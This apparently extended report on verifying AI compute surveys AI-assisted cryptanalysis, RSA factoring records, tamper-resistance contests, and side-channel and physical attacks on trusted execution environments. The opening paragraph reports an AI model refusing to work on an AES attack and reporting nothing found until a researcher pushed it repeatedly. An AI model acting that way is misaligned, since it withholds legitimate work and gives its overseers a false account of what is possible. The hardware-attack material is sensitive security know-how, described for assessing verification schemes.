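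Anthropic's account also shows how easily a search can fail when there is something to find. Two AI agents looked into the idea that eventually broke HAWK. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other kept working on it. In a parallel project on AES, the model at first refused to work on the problem, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the known attacks, and reported that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher prompted it several times over a few days to look for something new, it found a better attack on a shortened version of the cipher. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, the log would have recorded another failure to break AES.

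The AES result is also reassuring about AES itself. The new attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds, the same number as the best attacks in 2000, so the security margin has not changed. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack of its type, but it needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks of text, which no attacker could collect. Twenty-five years of public attacks, now with AI, have barely moved the limit of what attackers can break in AES, whereas one week was enough to move it for HAWK. Far fewer people have examined newer designs, and AI makes it easy to give those designs the scrutiny they have missed.

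Checking attacks may become harder than finding them. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it worked. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because it runs from start to finish and produces the key. Organizers who expect AI-generated entries should ask for working demonstrations wherever possible. Otherwise the judges will fall behind, and "no confirmed breaks" may only mean that nobody has checked the submissions.

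### A standing target: the RSA numbers

A contest with a final date shows whether a candidate survived until that date. The RSA factoring challenge has run for much longer and shows something more useful, which is how much work an attack takes. RSA is a public-key system from 1977 whose security depends on the difficulty of *factoring*, or recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company behind it published a list of such products of increasing size and offered cash for their factors. It stopped paying in 2007, but people have kept attacking the remaining numbers.

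The RSA Factoring Challenge hardly needs a referee, because anyone can multiply the claimed factors and compare the result with the original number. Weis (2026), for example, printed the two factors he had found for an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*. The challenge numbers also increase in size by steps, so each success helps estimate how much computing the next size might need.

Until September 2026, the largest number anyone had publicly factored from the list was RSA-250, in February 2020. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September, and Gudipati (2026) recorded the result the next day in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. According to *New RSA number factored*, a key of that size is about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. Weis factored RSA-896 on 19 September. He used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors, and the run took ten days and about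 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $790,000 of computing, although Ivezic (2026) says in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used idle machines. A third number, the 895-bit RSA-270, was also factored in 2026.

These results came from faster engineering and not from new mathematics, as *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, points out. To estimate what larger keys would cost, one can use the approximate running time of the best published method, the number field sieve. For a number *N* it grows in proportion to

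exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or some 900 GPU-years. At the same assumed price, that is about $24 million, which a government could easily afford. RSA-2048, the size in common use, would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. These estimates ignore practical problems such as memory and hold only as long as nobody finds a better method. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found two ways to lower the cost of attacking 1,024-bit keys.

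A verifier could compare a price like this with what a cheater stands to gain. An organiser could set a similar target for attestation by publishing a chip's public key and a false statement about its workload. A valid signature on that statement would prove a break, and anyone could check it. The target could stay open for the life of the chip.

But a standing target also has weaknesses, one of which is that a long gap between records may reflect a lack of effort rather than the difficulty of the problem. Nobody set a factoring record in the six and a half years before September 2026, which might have suggested that factoring had reached a plateau. However, the target carried no prize, and few people had been putting much effort into it. Once people moved the software to better hardware, they set two records in 16 days.

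Small steps also give no warning of a completely new attack. Researchers broke the whole SIKE family within weeks, from the smallest version to the largest. Estimates for RSA have also been badly wrong. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of its inventors, thought that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, but volunteers factored it in 1994.

A public record also gives little evidence about attacks that people keep private. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed". The companies have not named the affected systems or published their methods, but they said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.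 *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key systems.

If Prince is right, RSA had a weakness that nobody published in almost fifty years of open attack. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious it is. As of 1 December, the largest RSA number publicly factored was still RSA-896, so anyone relying on the challenge alone would have seen no sign of trouble. The news also matters for AI chips, because Nvidia's H100 signs its attestations with an elliptic-curve key. If the weakness allows forgery in practice, a verifier could no longer trust those signatures, however well the chip protected its key.

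### Is a late break a failure or a success?

Anthropic describes the HAWK attack as "cryptography research working as intended". NIST publishes candidates so that people can find flaws before anyone depends on them, as happened with Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK. None of the three became a standard, so the flaws did little harm beyond spoiling some experiments and wasting the designers' time. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, likewise argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography. On this view, the alternative was to adopt one of these designs after a private review and learn of the flaw years later, or leave it for an enemy to find.

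Experts can study a design for several years and still miss a fatal flaw. Castryck and Decru published their attack on SIKE less than four weeks after NIST had decided to keep studying it. Nothing in the procedure ensured that they would find the attack then and not five years later, after manufacturers had built SIKE into millions of devices. At least two of the 15 designs that reached the third round failed in 2022, after more than four years of review. The sample is too small to give a general failure rate, and it is unusual because both designs relied on relatively unfamiliar mathematics.

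A flawed design is also insecure before anyone reports the flaw. Bernstein gives the example of MD5, a hash function from 1992 that did not come from a competition. Researchers announced MD5 collisions in 2004. In 2012, analysts found that the Flame malware had been exploiting such collisions since at least 2010, using a technique that was missing from the open literature and must have taken world-class expertise. A state that broke a verification system would have even more reason to keep the attack secret, since publishing it would end its usefulness.

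The two answers are compatible. A break before deployment is a success for the people who would have used the design, but it is also bad news about every other design that passed the same review, because it shows that the reviewers could miss a serious flaw for that long. After the HAWK break, a sensible verifier would lower its estimate of *d* for the human review of 2024 and ask for the surviving candidates to be attacked again with current AI models. Any that survived would deserve more trust than they had before HAWK was broken.

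For AI compute verification, the value of a clean record also depends on how easily owners can replace the hardware. Three or four years without a break would be a weak basis for trusting a design that nobody can change for the next decade, but a reasonable one for trusting an add-on board that owners can replace in a month and that the parties could keep attacking while they use it.

Some cryptographers are asking for better records of failed attacks, which would make survival easier to interpret. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, reviewed some of Anthropic's other results. Lattices are the mathematical basis of several post-quantum systems. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra structure, but against NIST's current standards it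 needs far more computation than known attacks. Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on mainstream systems built on lattices without that structure. CIRG counted this, together with new theoretical results, as "meaningful evidence" for the security of those systems.

CIRG wants AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. In most competitions, cryptanalysts publish only their successes, so nobody knows whether a candidate survived a hundred serious attempts or three. The organiser of a verification contest could pay attackers for a short report on each failed attempt, covering the parts they examined, the equipment and AI models they used, and the hours they spent. A verifier could then see that, say, forty teams had worked on the protocol and only one had opened the enclosure.

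## What public contests have shown about tamper resistance

There is no public record of a contest to break into an enclosure built for an AI server, so the evidence must come from other hardware. In 2020 DARPA paid outsiders to attack experimental processors over the internet. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, offered a prize in 2024 for extracting a secret locked inside a chip that costs about a dollar. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, spent years defeating the seals that inspectors rely on to show whether anyone has opened a container or a meter. The kind of access attackers had differed greatly among these cases, and the results mean little unless the reader knows what it was.

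### DARPA's bounty and the Morpheus processor

In July 2020, DARPA launched a bounty called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT) to test processors it was funding (DARPA, 2020). The processors were meant to stop intruders from exploiting common software mistakes. The University of Michigan, MIT, Lockheed Martin, and a joint team from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International supplied the designs.

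DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty* (2020) did not test physical tampering, because the groups had not yet made the chips they had designed. They had instead loaded their designs onto reprogrammable chips in Amazon's data centres. The bounty invited participants to connect online and attack "the software layer" running on these machines. Synack, the security company that ran the bounty, admitted only its own vetted researchers and people who did well in a qualifying contest. More than 500 people registered for that contest, and 24 qualified.

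DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the designs, or about 22 hours each on average. They found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three high-severity, but none in the University of Michigan's processor, Morpheus. Morpheus was the second most popular of the seven targets, according to the university's *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* (2021).

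Morpheus encrypts details of a running program that an intruder would need, and changes the keys so that anything the intruder learns soon goes out of date. According to the University of Michigan, it reshuffles these details twenty times a second. But the bounty used a simpler version, which its designers, Harris, Verma and colleagues, describe in *Morpheus II*. This version changed its keys only at startup or when it detected a security violation, and it left out some of the original design's protection for data.

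The 535 researchers who attacked Morpheus targeted a mock medical database that contained known flaws. They knew what software it ran and had the tools to build their own test programs, but they did not get the exact program on the machine and could only send requests to its web server. Harris and colleagues also excluded several kinds of attack from the design's claims, including physically disturbing the chip to cause errors and interfering with how it starts up. In their own tests of six types of attack, Morpheus II stopped four. The other two exploited data that this version did not protect.

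The publicity about Morpheus overstated the evidence. IEEE Spectrum's *Morpheus Turns a CPU Into a Rubik's Cube to Defeat Hackers* opens by crediting Morpheus with surviving all 13,000 hours, although DARPA's figure covers every design in the bounty. An equal split among seven targets would give Morpheus fewer than 1,900 hours, about one person's working year, though a popular target probably got more. Todd Austin, who led the Michigan team, was more careful, telling IEEE Spectrum that he considers Morpheus hackable but "super hard to hack". His team could not find out where the attackers had got stuck because the terms of the bounty barred the designers from talking to them.

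### What the same bounty found in other designs

MIT's entry, Sanctum, is more relevant to AI compute verification because it is a kind of trusted execution environment, designed to protect a program even from someone who controls the operating system. In Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top of DARPA's hardware bug bounty*, one researcher describes breaking Sanctum four times and CHERI, the Cambridge and SRI design, twice. These were apparently six of the ten vulnerabilities found in the whole bounty. The researcher had joined Synack through the qualifying contest, so DARPA might have missed all six if it had used only the company's existing team.

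The researcher began by reading the code, which both groups had published. Sanctum's flaws were in its firmware, and CHERI's were in the system software around the processor. This fits DARPA's finding that most of the critical flaws came from the way hardware, firmware and operating system worked together. Flaws of this sort are often quick to repair. The designers fixed some during the bounty, four according to the results announcement and three according to DARPA's later summary.

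Attackers had different levels of access to Morpheus and Sanctum, so the results don't show that Morpheus is more secure. The researcher who attacked Sanctum had full control of the operating system, because Sanctum was supposed to withstand that. Morpheus's attackers had to get in from outside. The owner of an AI server starts with at least as much access as the researcher had on Sanctum, and can also take the machine apart.

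DARPA (2021) later released the bounty's test platform as open source. The organiser of a verification contest could use a similar platform to let people attack the firmware and logic of a guarantee processor before anyone manufactures it. Each extra participant would cost little, since the organiser would not have to ship hardware.

### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi held a public contest that allowed physical attacks on its RP2350, a microcontroller (a small processor built into other products) with detectors for some kinds of physical interference. The company launched the chip in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, where 30,000 attendees received a badge containing it. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a 128-bit secret from the chip's permanent memory. Hackaday (2024) reported a deadline of 7 September, about a month after the launch.

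Nobody claimed the prize, so Raspberry Pi doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Its *30,000 badges and still no hack* emphasized the number of chips in circulation, but far fewer were probably under attack. One reader commented that he had not wanted to permanently alter his badge and had only just managed to buy a board with the chip on it. Raspberry Pi sold that board for $5, so the obstacle was supply rather than price.

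Raspberry Pi had received four valid entries by the new deadline, and it announced them in *Security through transparency*. All four required physical access to the chip. The rules offered a single $20,000 prize, but the company paid each winner the full amount, $80,000 in all. Hextree, the security firm that helped run the contest, had also been commissioned to test the chip separately and found a further weakness.

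| Finder | What failed | Access needed | In the next revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | The security settings the chip reads as it starts | Physical access | Fixed |
| Marius Muench | The check that the chip runs only approved software | Physical access | Fixed |
| Kévin Courdesses | The same check, at another point | An opened chip package and custom equipment built on a limited budget | Fixed |
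| IOActive, a security company | The secrecy of the permanent memory, in part | An opened chip and specialist laboratory equipment | Not fixed |
| Hextree, under contract | A lock on part of the permanent memory | Physical access | Fixed |

If the contest had closed after the first month, the organiser could have announced that the chip was unbroken, but that would have been very weak evidence of tamper resistance. Muench called his entry "a multi-month project" with many dead ends. The prize also doubled in the meantime and more boards went on sale, so nobody can tell how much the extra time alone changed the result.

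Strict rules might also have kept the contest from exposing the only weakness in the table that the next revision left in place. IOActive's winning entry exposed it by opening the chip's package, which one other winning entry also did. An unnamed commenter on Hackaday, apparently from Raspberry Pi, thought the rules excluded opening the package because the company wanted attacks that were easy to repeat. IOActive expects its method to work on other chips that use the same type of memory, though it had not tested any when the results came out. If it does work on them, the contest will have produced evidence about chips that are much more expensive than the one-dollar part it tested.

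The company said it had overestimated its interference detectors and the cost and difficulty of some attacks. A verifier would need those estimates to judge whether cheating is worthwhile. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues), a later research paper by the winners and a Hextree founder, describes the attacks.

### How Raspberry Pi repaired the chip

Raspberry Pi began selling a corrected version at the end of July 2025, less than a year after the original. The company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that engineers replaced the start-up code and corrected the circuit around the memory by changing only some of the wiring layers. The company stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock from distributors. For the weakness in the memory itself, it promised guidance on storing secrets in a form that would be harder to recover.

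The new version did not fix chips already in use, and Raspberry Pi had sold over half a million boards by then. Some owners could turn off the affected functions, but two of the winning attacks had no such workaround when the company announced them. Owners can at least replace a $5 board, and the owner of an AI server could likewise replace an add-on board if the flaw were there.

Raspberry Pi launched a second $20,000 challenge along with the new version, this time to recover a key from the chip's AES software through a side channel. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) reported no success after about three months. After almost six months without a winner, the company removed one of the software's layers of protection and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) also invited anyone who had found a leak to get in touch, even without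 a complete attack.

Removing a layer of protection from a target that nobody has broken is a sensible way to learn more from a contest. If attackers then succeed, the organiser learns how much the target's security depended on that layer. If they still fail, the organiser has somewhat more reason to trust the remaining protection. Cryptographers similarly learn about a cipher by attacking versions of it with fewer rounds.

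### Seals that opened in under a minute

The winners of the first RP2350 challenge only had to extract the secret. They could ruin any number of chips, and nobody inspected the chips afterwards, so the challenge did not test tamper evidence. Most of the data on tamper evidence come from the Los Alamos team, an appointed group that studied seals for many years. Its leader, Roger Johnston, later ran a similar team at Argonne National Laboratory.

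Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported on 94 kinds of seal, most of them in widespread use. The team defeated all 94, meaning it got at whatever each seal protected without leaving evidence that the usual inspection would detect. Its 132 successful attacks took an average of 4.3 minutes and cost an average of $56, and the slowest took just over two hours.

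Ten years later the team had studied 244 seals in detail and defeated all of those too. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, gives figures for the fastest attack on each:

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Added cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 9 cents | 62 cents |
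| Time to think of the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The times are for one well-practised person. Learning to carry out an attack often took much longer than thinking of it, but the owner of a data centre would have plenty of time to practise between inspections. Across the 393 attacks in the study, each extra dollar in a seal's price added only 0.3 seconds, on average, to the time needed to defeat it. The team had not yet found a seal that required a high-tech attack, even among those for nuclear applications.

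However, the evidence that inspectors would have been fooled is weaker than it might seem from these figures. The team confirmed only 7 per cent of the attacks, about 28, in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7 per cent passed a more informal test. For 52 per cent, the team demonstrated or explained the attack to the users and convinced them that it would work. For the remaining 34 per cent, it had no users to ask and relied on its own judgement. Its judgement may well be good, since the team had so much experience, but a verifier would want many more blind tests before estimating the chance of catching a cheater.

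Johnston also found that 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures. Most of these changed how people install and inspect the seal, without requiring a new one. Inspectors do better when they know the likely attacks and have practised on defeated seals. The 43-second figure therefore describes seals as people were using them, and better inspection could improve the result considerably.

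Johnston blamed the remaining weakness on how ordinary seals work. A seal has to record that someone opened it and keep that record until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to erase the sign or fit a counterfeit. His alternative is an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds secret information from the start and destroys it on detecting interference. The attacker then has no sign of entry to erase and has to recreate the destroyed information instead. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes. The flexHEG enclosure uses the same principle by erasing its signing key. Its security therefore depends on whether the sensors detect the intrusion in time, a question the seal studies barely address.

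Members of the public attack seals too. *Dark Tangent's Tamper Evident Contest RULES*, written by the founder of DEF CON, set up a contest on sealed packages for the 2010 conference and told participants to bring their own tools. A later programme for the conference's *Tamper Evident Village* offered timed contests and one in which people could work on a single item at leisure and try to beat the best attempt so far. In the *Tamper Evident Contest* at SAINTCON, another security conference, beginners remove seals without leaving residue, while advanced players break into nested packages and swap the contents. These events show that organisers can test tamper evidence in public with cheap materials. But they often reward speed, whereas a cheating owner would care far more about passing the next inspection.

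### Contests on chip designs at CSAW and IEEE HOST

Several current hardware contests use no physical target. In the 2025 contest at CSAW, a student security competition associated with New York University, teams of up to four used generative AI to hide malicious changes in the design of an AES circuit. CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025) set easy, medium and hard versions and required every entry to be open source. Software checked whether the circuits worked, and human judges then confirmed compliance with the rules and awarded further points.

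In IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* (2026), held at the hardware security conference in May, red teams had to use language models to hide malicious circuits in small benchmark designs, and blue teams had to find them. Texas A&M SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026), held at a chip-design conference in July, was for attackers only. Participants built AI agents that found flaws or inserted malicious circuits with little human help. Judges scored how often the agents succeeded and how well they worked across different designs.

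An organiser could use these formats to examine a published guarantee processor. Repeating the contest for every revision would cost little, and AI agents could take part on the same terms as people. But these contests concern what someone might hide in a design before manufacture. They don't test whether the factory built that design, whether an owner could extract a key from the finished chip, or whether an inspector would notice an opened enclosure.

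### How these targets compare with an AI accelerator

The table uses Nvidia's H100 as the example of an AI accelerator, at the price of $30,000 assumed earlier.

| | FETT processors | RP2350 | Seals | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a sample | Free to participants, online | About $1 | From under $1 | About $30,000 |
| Size | No physical sample | 7 millimetres square in the smaller version | Usually small enough to hold | About 8 square centimetres of silicon, plus memory |
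| Supply | More than 980 online copies | 30,000 badges, and boards in shops | As many as an attacker cares to buy | On sale subject to export controls, but expensive to destroy |
| Openness | Code for Sanctum and CHERI public | Good documentation and one type of core public; complete chip design private | Construction visible once taken apart | Mostly secret |

At the bulk price of 80 cents, the 30,000 chips in the DEF CON badges would cost $24,000, less than a single H100. Giving ten teams three H100s each would cost $900,000, and the RP2350 results suggest that three per team is too few. Attackers on a new chip spend much of their time on dead ends, and some methods destroy the chip. Sponsors could perhaps afford a few dozen accelerators, but not enough for an open contest in which anyone can try on a free weekend.

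An attacker who wants the H100's attestation key needs to understand only the parts of the chip that store and use it, so the chip's size, about 80 billion transistors, is less of an obstacle than it seems. Nvidia's secrecy about those parts is a bigger obstacle, since reverse engineering them would use up scarce samples.

The FETT results apply best to the firmware of a TEE or a guarantee processor, where people can find serious flaws by reading the code and attacking remote copies. They have almost no bearing on an enclosure. The RP2350 results apply to a small processor that an owner can touch, and they are a reason not to trust built-in detectors just because the maker says they work. An enclosure would add a barrier that the contestants did not face, and a dedicated security chip might have stronger protection than a one-dollar microcontroller. Even so, people with limited budgets broke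 a chip designed to resist them, and a state would have far more money.

The seal results apply most directly to the boxes around network monitors. Ordinary seals on these boxes deserve little trust unless trained inspectors have shown in blind tests that they can detect good attacks. There is still no comparable public evidence about enclosures that erase their own keys.

### A trial for a server enclosure

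The price of AI chips need not prevent such a trial, because attackers can test an enclosure without a working accelerator inside it. An organiser could fit each enclosure with a heater that gives off as much heat as the real chip (up to about 700 watts for an H100), the usual power and data connections, and a small guarantee processor holding a signing key. At an assumed $2,000 each, 220 units would cost $440,000, less than the price of fifteen H100s.

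Twenty teams could each get five units and several months to practise on them. Each team would then attack three more units, trying to make the processor sign a false usage report and return the unit looking untouched. The organiser would mix these 60 units with 60 that nobody had attacked and give all 120 to inspectors without telling them which were which. A team would score a full break only if the false signature was valid and the inspectors passed the unit. The organiser would also record every practice unit that erased its key, because those failures show how much practice an attack needs.

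If the inspectors or the erased keys exposed all 60 attempts, the result would support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent against attackers of that skill, since a system with a lower rate would catch all 60 less than 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The support would be weaker if the attempts were not independent, which is likely because three attempts by one team would probably be similar. The 60 untouched units would show how often inspectors wrongly suspect tampering.

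Half the teams should receive the enclosure's complete design. If they succeed much more often or much more cheaply than the others, the design relies heavily on secrecy, as Petrie and Aarne suspect much hardware security does. A verifier should then give more weight to the informed teams' results, because a state that owns thousands of units can probably work out the design.

To learn whether a public contest is good enough, the organiser would also need an appointed team with full documents, more units and a larger budget, working on the same enclosure without seeing the public entries. If the public teams find *A* flaws, the appointed team finds *B*, and *C* flaws appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

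*A* × *B* / *C*

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If the public teams find eight flaws and the appointed team finds six, with four in common, the estimate is 12 flaws in total. The two groups together would have found ten, leaving about two undiscovered. The formula assumes that the groups search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is quite true, and hard flaws that both groups miss would make the estimate too low.

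The public found four weaknesses in the RP2350, and Hextree reported one more. The lack of overlap hints that others remain undiscovered, but five weaknesses are far too few to estimate how many. For the enclosure, a large overlap between the public and appointed teams' findings would suggest that public attackers can test physical protection about as well as appointed ones. If the appointed team found several serious breaks that all twenty public teams had missed, the sceptics would be right about enclosures, and a lack of public breaks should carry little weight.

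The trial should also include a long run without attackers to measure false alarms. At the earlier example rate of one per enclosure every ten years, 100 enclosures would produce about ten false alarms a year, enough for the organiser to notice.

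## Side-channel and physical attacks on chips that attest

The enclosure trial would let attackers use any method. Most contests are narrower, because a referee can count an attack only if it breaks a claim the designers made, and designers make no claims about attacks they overlooked or chose not to guard against. Such attacks have often broken chips that hold secret keys, so a contest's rules could steer attackers away from the weaknesses that matter.

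### Keys that leak through time and power

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can work out a secret key by timing enough of the calculations that use it, because some steps take longer for one value of the key than for another. In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published a way to recover keys from smart cards by measuring their power consumption, which, like the timing attack, doesn't require a flaw in the cipher.

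These leaks are usually tiny compared with the random variation around them, but averaging brings them out. If the key shifts a measurement by δ on average, and the random variation has a standard deviation of σ, the leak begins to stand out after a number of measurements of about

*n* ≈ (σ/δ)²

If the noise is 100 times as large as the leak, an attacker needs 10,000 measurements to average the noise down to the size of the leak. Noise alone is a weak defence, because doubling it only quadruples the number of measurements needed. It may be enough to protect a stolen bank card that the owner will cancel the next day, but a prover can measure its own chips for years. Designers prefer to remove the leak at its source, for example by writing software that takes the same time for every key.

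### The leak that the AES review missed

NIST knew about Kocher's work when it chose AES. In its final report, NIST compared how easily programmers could protect each finalist against timing and power attacks, and it treated table lookups as safe from timing attacks. Fast AES software relied on these lookups, in which the processor fetches a result from a table instead of computing it. But processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a *cache*, so the time a lookup takes can depend on the key.

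In 2005 Bernstein recovered a complete AES key by timing a server's replies from another computer. The same year, Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered the key to an encrypted disk from 65 milliseconds of measurements, using a program running on the same machine. Programmers responded by writing AES software that avoids the lookup tables whose access times had leaked the keys, and from 2010 Intel sold processors with dedicated AES instructions. These fixes left the cipher unchanged, although Bernstein blamed its design more than the programmers, because it made fast software without timing leaks very hard to write.

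The reviewers had some warning. In 1996 Kocher mentioned caches as a possible source of leaks, and two years later John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier and two colleagues suggested that ciphers with large tables might be vulnerable. But nobody had demonstrated such an attack, and the competition's cryptanalysts concentrated on the mathematics. A specification doesn't show how long a lookup takes on a real processor, so an organiser would need working prototypes as well as documents for the parts of a verification system that hold keys.

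Side-channel results are also hard to compare because each laboratory measures a different chip with different equipment. Télécom ParisTech, a French engineering school, started the DPA Contest in 2008 to address this. It published power measurements from a chip running DES, and entrants competed to recover the key from as few measurements as possible. Later editions used AES, including a version with countermeasures. Because everyone had the same data, a better score reflected a better method of analysis. The scores didn't reflect how hard the measurements would be to obtain, although one edition asked entrants to make their own.

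### Intel SGX and its successors

In 2015 Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that protects part of a program. Three years later, two research teams independently found Foreshadow, an attack that let software on the machine read SGX's protected memory and recover its attestation keys. Intel issued updates and replaced the keys. In 2019 researchers used Plundervolt, an attack through the processor's own power management, to cause errors in protected calculations. Intel released an update that locks the controls the attack used.

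*Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) explains why such failures kept recurring. Many leaks come from features that make modern processors fast, such as caches, so they affect almost every TEE product and can expose attestation keys. Updates also take time to reach machines. In 2022 researchers recovered the master key of the Secret Network blockchain because it still accepted machines without the fix for a known flaw. An owner who wants to cheat has a motive to delay updates, so a verifier would need to set a deadline for installing them.

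Newer TEEs protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX. These newer TEEs have failed too. A timeline on the personal blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023), the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered data, and two attacks on TDX in 2024. In early 2025, Google found a weak check that could let AMD processors accept malicious low-level code.

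### Physical attacks from autumn 2025

In September and October 2025, academics disclosed three attacks on the connection between a processor and its memory. The first, Battering RAM, came from researchers at KU Leuven and British colleagues, who had broken AMD's protections a year earlier with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. The second, WireTap, came from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University, and extracted an attestation key from a machine that counted as fully trusted, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The third, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended this work to the newer memory in current servers. A fourth attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), followed in September 2026. The researchers disclosed it to Intel and AMD before publishing.

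| | Disclosed | Systems affected | What failed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Protection of data in memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX | Secrecy of an attestation key | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy of attestation keys on Intel, and of other signing keys on AMD | Under $1,000 |
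| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Protection against stale data in memory; on TDX, the accuracy of attestation reports | $159 |

All four attacks require physical access to the server. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop requires brief physical access by someone who already controls the server's software. An outsider would struggle to get both in a guarded data centre, but a prover has both from the day it buys the server.

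The prices in the table are much lower than experts had expected. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than 1 per cent of that, using second-hand instruments, and think hobbyists could do the same. Raspberry Pi also overestimated the cost of some attacks on its microcontroller. These figures exclude the researchers' time, which probably cost far more than the equipment. Even so, a verifier who relied on the $170,000 estimate would have badly misjudged whether cheating would pay.

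TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, although the researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the TEE in the main processor. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge attestations for that processor, they could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. The checks passed while the AI work ran without any TEE protection. A verifier of AI computing could therefore receive valid signatures from genuine chips and still be wrong about which machine did the work.

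Nobody seems to have published an extraction of the H100's own attestation key, but that is weak evidence that the key is safe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how difficult Nvidia's system is to inspect, and researchers seldom publish failed attempts on a $30,000 chip.

A full repair is unlikely for servers already in use. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that the repair requires new hardware and that waiting for it is not realistic at present. Both papers instead propose relying on people, by having a trusted organisation vouch for a machine or by accepting only processors known to be in secure places. In AI compute verification, this works only if someone other than the owner guards the building.

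The weakness is not inherent in TEEs, however. SGX originally used stronger memory encryption on personal computers, and *TEE Anchor* notes that it resisted this type of attack. But it could protect only 512 megabytes. Cloud companies wanted to protect up to a terabyte, so Intel accepted weaker guarantees to protect more memory. A guarantee processor would need far less memory than a cloud server, so its designers might be able to keep the stronger encryption. An organiser could require this encryption for entry, then pay attackers to test how much it helps.

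### Attacks through software in 2026

Intel and AMD have generally repaired flaws that an attacker can exploit with software alone. In April 2026, researchers published Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud company read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP and forge their attestation reports. It needed no physical access and always succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* shows that the company had already released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025.

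In November 2026, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Mior, a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked does not address. Someone who controls the server's start-up and management software could again alter protected memory and forge attestation reports. The test on protected memory worked in all 1,000 attempts, but the team tried only one processor. AMD had prepared some firmware in August and planned to give server makers the rest in December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The report also covers Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google used to recover a disk-encryption key from a protected virtual machine. AMD has issued updates for that flaw too.

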